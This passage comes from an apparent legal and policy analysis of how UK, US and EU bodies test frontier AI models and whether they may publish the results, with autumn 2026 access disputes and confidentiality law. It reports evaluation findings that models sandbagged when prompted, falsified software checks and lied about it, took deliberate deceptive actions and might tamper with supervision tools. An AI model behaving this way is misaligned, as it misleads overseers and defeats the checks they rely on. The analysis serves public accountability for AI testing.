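Ministers have been reluctant even to confirm which models AISI tests. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. In a written answer for the government, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) declined to give "a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

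Questions about Grok, xAI's model, also received no direct answer. Asked whether AISI had assessed it for harms before launch, Narayan (2026) replied in *Grok* on 10 February that the institute regularly tested models from leading labs, but would not say which. Asked what information the department held on the assessment, Narayan again refused to name the models tested in a second *Grok* answer (2026), dated 5 March, and did not confirm that an assessment existed. People can also request such records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000.

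The commercial reason makes sense before a launch, when competitors could learn from a confirmed test that a new model is close. It is less convincing for a model already on sale. A uniform refusal does prevent people from working out which models AISI has not tested, which they could do if ministers confirmed every test that had taken place. But it also hides which results AISI has left unpublished, because MPs who do not know that a test happened cannot ask why its results never appeared.

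Ministers made exceptions to the refusal to comment. On 27 March, Narayan's answer on national security (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as labs that had fixed vulnerabilities AISI found before release. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) relayed AISI's finding about the offensive cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, a week after the company announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. After the August incident, Narayan told The Indian Express that two leading models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions", a firmer description than AISI's own. Ministers can therefore relax the policy, and they seem to have done so most readily when they had a threat to explain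 or an achievement to advertise.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 followed a stricter rule, which the AI Security Institute stated in an appendix: "We do not label specific models or companies." The report drew on tests of more than 30 systems, but most of its trend charts show only the best result achieved by each date. The institute's May 2024 results identified five anonymised models by colour, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), so a reader could follow one model from test to test.

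Some of the findings are useful without the models' names. The report found that models could sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in tests, when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. Other findings are less useful without names. AISI found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards, as another released six months earlier. A company choosing between the two would want to know which one was harder to jailbreak.

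Informed readers could also guess some of the anonymised names, because the charts place results by the model's release date and few developers release leading models in any given month. Anonymity therefore protects a developer's reputation less than the policy implies. Readers who guess wrongly may blame another company's model.

Anonymous publication still has legal advantages. It reduces the risk of revealing a confidence or libelling a company, and AISI can include results from unreleased model versions without disclosing that they exist. The August incident would have been hard to report anonymously, because outsiders could have traced much of the activity themselves. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the Trends Report would be published regularly.

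### The access dispute of autumn 2026

A developer that dislikes a report may be able to withhold its next model without having to win in court. In September 2026 AISI lost early access to an important model, although the known reasons had more to do with American policy than with anything AISI had published.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a June letter in which the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it would have been difficult to separate foreign nationals from the rest. An agreement between Anthropic and the British government could not have overridden the order.

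Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI maintained "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers. Mint reports that de Zoete also pointed to AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release.

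The letter shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. AISI could tell Parliament that it had no access and pass on Anthropic's explanation, but it did not claim that the company had broken any obligation. Parliament was also having trouble getting answers. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

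*Politico* first reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. Mint attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government stressed that AISI was still working with both companies.

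On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks working with American officials and the labs to "retain access" to powerful models before release. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not name all the models. Google was not one of the companies named in the White House request, so access to Argon did not show that the dispute was over. AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that AISI could still test OpenAI's newest models, though American officials may have tested Astra first.

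There is little sign that the dispute made AISI publish less. AISI reported Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, four days after the *Politico* story, and published another study of Mythos 5's conduct on 23 October. Both were unwelcome publicity for companies whose next models AISI wanted to test. Outsiders cannot tell whether it softened or dropped anything else, because they do not know what it tested or what the agreements allow.

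An American review before British testing could still affect what AISI publishes. If AISI receives a model only days before launch, it has less time to run tests, check transcripts and hear the developer's objections. American officials might also attach their own conditions. Narayan was cautious about how long the October arrangement would last, saying that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

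AISI can usually test a model after launch as an ordinary customer, but it could not do this with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was not offering the model to the public. If developers restrict more of their strongest models to approved partners, AISI will have fewer chances to test after launch the models it could not test early.

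## The United States: publication by agency discretion, and its suspension in 2026

The American government had early access to the models that AISI struggled to get in autumn 2026, but by then its own testing centre, CAISI, had almost stopped publishing its findings. CAISI had the legal power to publish them, because Congress has expressly authorised its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to publish technical results. AISI, by contrast, relies on the general powers of a government department. But no statute requires NIST to use its power, so CAISI publishes when officials allow it, and in June 2026 they reportedly told it to stop.

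### NIST's powers

CAISI relies on the legal authority of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, because no Act of Congress created it. Under 15 U.S.C. 272, the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, may conduct computer science research and enter into agreements with companies, among other activities. The secretary may also publish technical data from NIST's work when the data matter to science, industry or the public and are not available elsewhere. A report on how often a commercial model falsifies its own checks would fit that description fairly well.

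Congress added a section on AI, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, at the start of 2021. It requires NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, and permits NIST's director to support work on benchmarks, auditing methods and the safety of AI systems. Neither section mentions frontier models or testing before release, but a developer could hardly argue that evaluating a language model falls outside them.

The choice between "shall" and "may" determines whether anyone can force CAISI to publish. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific action. NIST must advance standards, but no provision requires it to publish a particular model's results. Someone who wanted an unpublished evaluation would do better to request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

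The America COMPETES Act of 2007 comes a little closer to creating a duty to publish. It required the White House science office to issue principles that encourage civilian agencies to share research results and prevent officials from suppressing them. An agency that suppresses a finding can be embarrassed for violating these principles, but an outsider probably could not sue under them to obtain a particular report.

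According to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the evaluations. That wording lets officials decide whether to publish, and a later president could withdraw the instruction without asking Congress.

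### The agreements with developers

Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), governed by 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, and the company contributes its own and may also provide money. An agreement to test a model could take this form, with the developer supplying the model and CAISI supplying the testers.

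The CRADA statute protects information a partner provides more strictly than information the project produces. A laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner. If the project produces information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years.

If CAISI ran the earlier test of fifty software repairs under a CRADA, it could not publish what the developer's engineers had told it in confidence about their monitoring tool. The count of six in fifty would be a result of the research, so CAISI could keep it secret for five years if it were commercially sensitive enough to qualify, but the statute would not require this.

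It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with frontier developers are CRADAs, because CAISI does not appear to have published them. NIST calls CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, a CRADA. When the centre announced its original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it called them memoranda of understanding, but a document with that title could still meet the statutory definition of a CRADA. If the agreements are not CRADAs, the developers are protected by the agreements' terms and by the Trade Secrets Act, which applies either way.

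The agreements did not stop the centre from publishing results on American models. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before release and published afterwards. But of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, only a handful appeared as reports on named models in NIST's list of CAISI news. Most of what the centre learned seems to have stayed private even before it was told to stop publishing.

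### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The act covers trade secrets and, more broadly, a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus".

The act covers what officials learn from their own examinations as well as what a company hands over. A developer could therefore argue that it covers the six falsified repairs, because CAISI discovered them by examining the developer's model. CAISI could reply that a product's misbehavior is not a secret process or operation of the company. That argument would be much stronger after launch, when any customer could run a similar test. Before launch, the developer could argue that competitors would pay to know how well its next model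 works.

Courts have said more about when the law authorises a disclosure. The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities. When outsiders requested the reports, the agency that held them decided to release them, relying on Labor Department regulations. Chrysler sued to block the release.

The Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal statute. But it can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act is unlawful. The court also held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if the agency followed proper procedure in making it and Congress granted a power that reasonably covers such disclosures. The Labor Department's regulations failed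 because no statute gave the department such a power and the department had not put them out for public comment.

CAISI has a better argument than the Labor Department had, because Congress itself gave NIST the power to publish technical data. But 15 U.S.C. 272 does not mention companies' secrets, so a court might well read it as a power to publish NIST's own measurements, not to reveal what a developer had supplied in confidence. On that reading, CAISI could publish the count, at least once the model was on sale, but not the description of the monitoring tool.

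NIST could strengthen its position by issuing a regulation that states which results it will publish and when. It would have to invite public comment, and a developer could still challenge the regulation as going beyond what Congress allowed. Getting the developer's written consent before testing is simpler, since a company that has agreed to publication would have difficulty claiming the result is confidential.

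Unlike the English law of confidence, the Trade Secrets Act has no public interest defence, so an official could not justify revealing a secret by pointing to the danger to customers. A federal court can also issue an injunction to stop an agency from publishing, which an English court could not do to the Crown in an ordinary claim for breach of confidence. But a developer could not sue the federal government for libel, because Congress kept the government's immunity from such claims. CAISI would therefore run less legal risk than AISI in calling a model deceptive, provided that it revealed no secrets.

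### Reports on openly released foreign models

CAISI's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered security, censorship, performance and cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed the model's release in November 2025. The model is open-weight, which means its developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

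NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, illustrates what CAISI can publish about an open-weight model. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check its setup. It compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

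CAISI had nothing to keep confidential for DeepSeek, because it had received no information under a promise of secrecy, signed no testing agreement and needed no special access. The Trade Secrets Act was barely relevant, since anyone could study the model. CAISI also did not depend on DeepSeek's cooperation for future access, because it can download the next model if DeepSeek keeps releasing its weights.

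An unreleased American model raises all these problems. By contrast, an evaluator can usually record everything an open-weight model writes while it works, including its reasoning, and could publish a full transcript of deceptive behaviour without asking the developer.

The legal difference depends on how CAISI gets a model, not on the model's nationality. The DeepSeek report also gives named scores for American models that were already on sale. On a set of hard hacking problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%. CAISI estimated the DeepSeek score from part of the set. CAISI could presumably also have published its own tests of how often GPT-5.5 deceives users, subject to OpenAI's terms of use.

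CAISI described PortBench, a software test it built itself, but kept the tasks private because publishing them would have risked test contamination. Outsiders cannot rerun a private test, so it matters that CAISI said it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them by their results.

### The May agreements and the June order

On 5 May, four days after the DeepSeek report, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements covered tests before and after release, and developers could supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests give the government access to versions of the models that developers would not sell.

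Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website in May without explanation, and NIST's list of CAISI news did not include it on 4 June. Removing an announcement does not cancel an agreement, and two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the testing continued.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. NIST's director is only consulted, through the commerce secretary. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

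The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement.

The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the confidentiality terms were still open to negotiation. Those terms could restrict publication more than the Trade Secrets Act does. For example, if the government promised to keep every result secret, it could not publish even a count of deceptive acts, which the statute might have allowed.

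### What the order requires and what officials reportedly asked

About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The report, which the *Hindustan Times* republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and said the White House had told CAISI to take down the May announcement while officials finished the order.

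The text of the order contains neither instruction. It does not name CAISI or prohibit any agency from publishing. Its general provisions also preserve the authority the law grants to departments, including NIST's power to publish. The table compares the text with the press accounts.

| Matter | Text of the order | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Public model assessments | No ban | Officials told CAISI to stop issuing them |
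| Subject of the secrecy | A process for measuring cyber capabilities, and access to covered models | CAISI's model assessments generally |
| CAISI's own testing | No mention | It continues inside government |
| The May announcement | No mention | Officials had it taken down |
| The voluntary framework | No rule on whether to release it | Officials plan to show it only to participating companies |

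The scope of the secrecy matters most for findings of deception. A model that falsifies a software check and lies about it has not obviously displayed an advanced cyber capability, so the classified process need not cover that finding. Officials would have a better case for including a finding that an agent deceived a software maintainer to plant malicious code.

Cairncross's own authority over CAISI is unclear, because his office advises the president on cyber policy and does not run NIST. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, controls NIST and may have given Cairncross a role in running CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by *The Information* that Lutnick had asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the instruction came from people the secretary had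 asked to help run the centre.

An instruction not to use an optional power is probably lawful if the secretary or the president has approved it, no matter who passes it on. They do not have to publish a reason. If a statute required CAISI to publish, neither could cancel that duty with an order or a telephone call.

The halt was not complete. In July CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Khanna quoted its finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The evaluators described the open-weight release as still to come, so they probably used Moonshot's online service. Either the instruction did not cover foreign models or someone made an exception.

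### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and the White House finalised the framework that month. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions in reporting that only participating companies would see the details. The White House held staff-level meetings with industry to go over the document, and companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

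The government can keep a model's score confidential and still publish its testing framework, including any rules on whether a developer may object to a report or how long a promise of nondisclosure lasts. If the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has chosen not to publish a finding or has agreed never to publish it.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents.

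### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that leading models create serious security risks. He argued that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

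Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text lets him decide which models are "covered", but it requires the agencies to share assessments "as appropriate" without saying who decides what is appropriate.

On 3 August five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to six senior officials, mainly about the government's restrictions on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked what standards the administration used to judge a model's risk, which agencies made that judgment and what part CAISI played. They also asked how a company could challenge a decision and protect its confidential information. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have let the administration explain its rules publicly while withholding sensitive results.

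Khanna asked the most direct questions ten days later. He asked Lutnick to justify the block on CAISI's reports and the removal of documentation about the testing agreements. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and asked whether it would test for them in future. He requested a reply by 1 September.

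The Commerce Department can ignore such letters with little immediate consequence, because members of the minority party generally cannot issue a subpoena on their own. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes a complaint by Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covered the whole department, not only CAISI.

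### The centre's leadership and independence

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. Because no statute establishes CAISI, its director has no fixed term and no legal protection against dismissal. Transformer reported that a bill before the House would write the centre's role into law.

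In October the administration brought the centre closer to the president. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A week later CNA relayed a report that three senior officials from the testing centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

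Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

An informal reporting line makes it harder to find out who decided to withhold a result. Congress can ask NIST's director why he formally rejected a report, but if a White House adviser discourages the staff from finishing one, there may be no written decision to ask about. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though the article gives no example of an altered finding. Others saw an advantage in the move, because a centre close to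 the president might get more money and attention. Transformer had found in July that CAISI's tests had little influence on major decisions, which gives this argument some support, but greater influence inside government would not give the public more information.

### The security case and its critics

The White House has given little public explanation for the halt. Its spokeswoman told the *Journal* that implementing the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The order refers to new national security considerations. According to the Hindustan Times version, Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had privately pressed for security to play a larger part in evaluating models.

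A fuller case for the suspension would be that detailed cyber results could show a hostile state which model to steal or misuse, and that public scores might expose the classified threshold for "covered" models. Suppose CAISI reported a score of 70% on a hacking test for a model known to be covered and 50% for one known not to be. An outsider could infer that the NSA's threshold lay between those scores, and each further report would narrow the range. It would be reasonable to pause such reports while officials set the threshold.

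The critics' main argument is that secrecy itself harms security. Budd wrote that open findings help other researchers, who build on them. The five senators argued that customers and allies who cannot predict American decisions may turn to Chinese models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wanted officials to explain their decisions "in the public eye".

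Security concerns justify withholding some cyber results and methods, but not everything officials reportedly did. A list of companies that have agreed to testing reveals nothing about how to attack a network, so it is hard to see why CAISI had to take the announcement down. A concern about cyber secrets also makes it hard to explain what has been published since June. CAISI helped publish a report on Kimi K3's hacking ability, while its findings on Chinese censorship, which are of little use to an attacker, reportedly stopped appearing.

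The halt has also outlasted its stated purpose. In June the *Journal*'s sources tied it to the period when agencies were implementing the order. The framework was complete in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing. Officials may have found a new reason, or the benchmarking work may be unfinished, but they have not said so.

A narrower policy would keep cyber scores inside government and let CAISI publish other findings. After a model's launch, CAISI could name the model and report, for example, that it had falsified six of fifty software checks, while withholding the transcripts and the developer's secrets. The text of the June order does not prevent this, but the nondisclosure terms of the unpublished framework might.

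## The European Union: a power to test, with a duty of confidentiality

AISI and CAISI test models by agreement, but the European Commission can order a developer to give it access. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that dislikes a European report can withhold its next model from testing only if it is willing to pay a fine or stay out of the European market. But the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect developers' secrets and does not require it to publish its test results.

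### Ordering information and access

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). The Act calls such a company a provider. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

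The European Commission can start by requesting a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. The request must explain its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission suspected that a model was deceiving its users, it could ask for the provider's records of how often this happened.

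Before testing a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. It may test for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may investigate systemic risk without first gathering documents, but only for models classed as having systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, may prompt such an investigation but is not required.

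A suspicion of deceptive behaviour could meet either threshold. A provider might tell the Commission that its model reports failures honestly, but the office finds the supporting records insufficient to check the claim. Or the model might tamper with the tools used to supervise it and hide the tampering, which would be a reason to investigate a systemic risk.

The Commission's power to order access to an unreleased model is less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a provider could challenge such an order. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, and in urgent cases it can order them to keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement. But compulsory European tests will probably concern models already on the market, whose names are no longer secret.

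Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce the risk. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it can face a fine. A provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by formal decision.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

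The Commission can fine a provider only for what it did intentionally or negligently. If a model deceives people, the Commission would have to show, for example, that the provider failed to assess the risk or gave misleading answers about it, because selling such a model is not in itself an offence under Article 101. This affects publication, because European law more often requires the Commission to publish decisions about companies than test results about their products.

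### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information and data they obtain in their work. They must do so in a way that protects five interests in particular:

1. Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
2. The effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
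3. Public and national security
4. Criminal and administrative proceedings
5. Classified information

Only the first interest belongs mainly to the developer, so a developer's consent would not always be enough to allow publication. For example, the Commission could keep its test tasks secret under the second interest to prevent test contamination.

As in Britain and the United States, it is debatable whether the duty covers what the testers observe themselves. The phrase "information and data obtained" is broad enough to include a count of falsified software repairs. But the duty protects particular interests, which suggests that the Commission may publish information that harms none of them. The count is again a good candidate for publication if the model is on public sale, but a description of the provider's monitoring tool is not.

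Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. That list was written mainly for whistleblowers and journalists, and it is uncertain how much it would help a regulator that had compelled disclosure of the secret.

A more promising exception preserves the Commission's rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". If a model on sale was falsifying checks, a warning would need to name the model and describe the behaviour, but would not need to explain the provider's internal tools. However, the exception only preserves powers found elsewhere, so the Commission would still need a basis for issuing the warning.

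The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so they may not qualify. Even if they do, sharing a result with them would not make it public.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits Commission officials, even after they leave their jobs, from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies and their business relations. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that this duty covers information if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at risk objectively deserves protection.

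Bank Austria had taken part in a cartel and wanted the Commission to leave some details out of the published decision. The court held that a company fined for breaking competition law had no particular claim to keep the details of its conduct from the public. Likewise, a model provider could not rely on embarrassment alone to prevent publication, at least after the Commission had found an infringement. The provider's case would be stronger if it had broken no rule and competitors could learn something valuable from the publication about how it trains its models.

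### Whether the Commission may or must publish

In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 92 contains no publication clause. Article 101 provides only that the Commission should tell the board of member states about fines "as appropriate". The Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include any test results.

The lack of a duty to publish does not prevent publication. Bank Austria had argued that the Commission could publish only the kinds of decision that legislation required it to publish. The court rejected this and held that the EU institutions may generally make their acts public unless a rule, such as professional secrecy, prevents it. On this reasoning, the Commission could publish a decision to fine a model provider. Its power to publish a technical report is a little less certain, because the court was considering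 a formal decision, but it would be strange if the Commission could publish a finding of guilt without also being able to publish factual findings.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes further by requiring the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions against very large platforms and search engines (Article 80, reproduced in *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* by Prighter, a compliance company). The Commission must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, including any penalties, while taking the parties' confidential information into account. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers", imposes a nearly identical duty (Prighter's *Chapter 6*).

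Article 80 sets no deadline for publication. The Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2025. MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* reports that the Commission published the 181-page decision months after it had become public through a committee of the US House of Representatives. A customer worried about a deceptive model would want the information much sooner.

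In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office a similar duty for some AI systems. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75d, it must publish decisions that make a company's commitments binding, find non-compliance or impose penalties.

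The Omnibus also subjects the office's work on these systems to Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety checks. Article 17 requires authorities to publish any information they "consider to be relevant" to protecting end users, while respecting commercial secrecy. This duty is not limited to formal decisions, so it could cover a test result, though the office decides what is relevant.

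The Omnibus added no matching duties for models. The table compares the rules.

| Subject | Provision | What the Commission must publish |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | AI Act, Articles 92, 93 and 101 | No evaluation results, measures or fines |
| AI system supervised by the AI Office | AI Act, Articles 75a and 75d | Decisions on commitments, non-compliance and penalties, and information it considers relevant to end users |
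| Very large online platform or search engine | Digital Services Act, Article 80 | Main enforcement decisions |
| Digital gatekeeper | Digital Markets Act, Article 44 | Main enforcement decisions |

Oddly, the AI Office would have to publish a decision penalising a company for its chatbot, but the Commission would not have to publish a decision fining the same company over the model inside the chatbot. A provider could argue that legislators considered publication in July 2026 and chose not to require it for models. That choice is good evidence that no duty to publish exists, but it does not prohibit publication.

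Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on its own model, and the assistant falsifies software checks. The AI Office might be able to test the assistant as a system and publish a warning to its users under Article 17, even if it found no infringement. It could not use Article 17 to publish results from testing the model under Article 92, because the Omnibus applies Article 17 only to the office's supervision of systems. The office would have to test the assistant itself, or at least show that the result came from supervising it as a system.

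### How deeply the Commission can look

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how evaluations work in practice. When the European Commission orders access, its decision must specify the technical means, the components it wants to examine and the deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for proper testing.

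The Commission may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run the model. Testers may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it.

Such access would help with two problems AISI had in studying deception. The Commission could order a provider to supply the kind of reasoning that AISI could not fully see for two OpenAI models in July. Testers who can change the system's state could also remove a clue that a test is under way and see whether the model's behavior changes. But evidence from inside a company is more likely to be confidential, so the Commission might be able to prove more about a model's deception than it could publish.

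The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record access by the Commission's testers, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This reduces the risk of test contamination, but it may make some monitoring tools difficult to test. If the provider's tool works by reading logs, testers cannot find out whether it catches deceptive behaviour while the logs are off.

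When the logs are switched off, the Commission may hold the only record of what happened. A provider that disputes a count of six falsified repairs in fifty would need the Commission's transcripts to check it. Without them, the provider can reasonably complain that it cannot answer the finding.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. These criteria may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since many contract with developers. The provider may object that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

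Articles 78 and 339 both require experts to keep the provider's secrets. The Commission checks experts' security arrangements before appointing them and may end an appointment if an expert fails to protect confidential information. An academic who found a striking case of deception in this work could not use the provider's confidential material in a paper, even if the Commission had decided not to publish the finding.

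Experts and officials must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects the provider but could leave nobody able to check a published result. The Commission could reasonably keep the transcripts until any dispute about publication ended, because it would still need them to defend the finding.

### Redaction under Article 9

Article 9 of the implementing regulation sets out how the Commission separates secrets from the rest of a document. It applies to documents and other information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened with a possible fine in view. The Commission may take the supplier of a document through the following steps:

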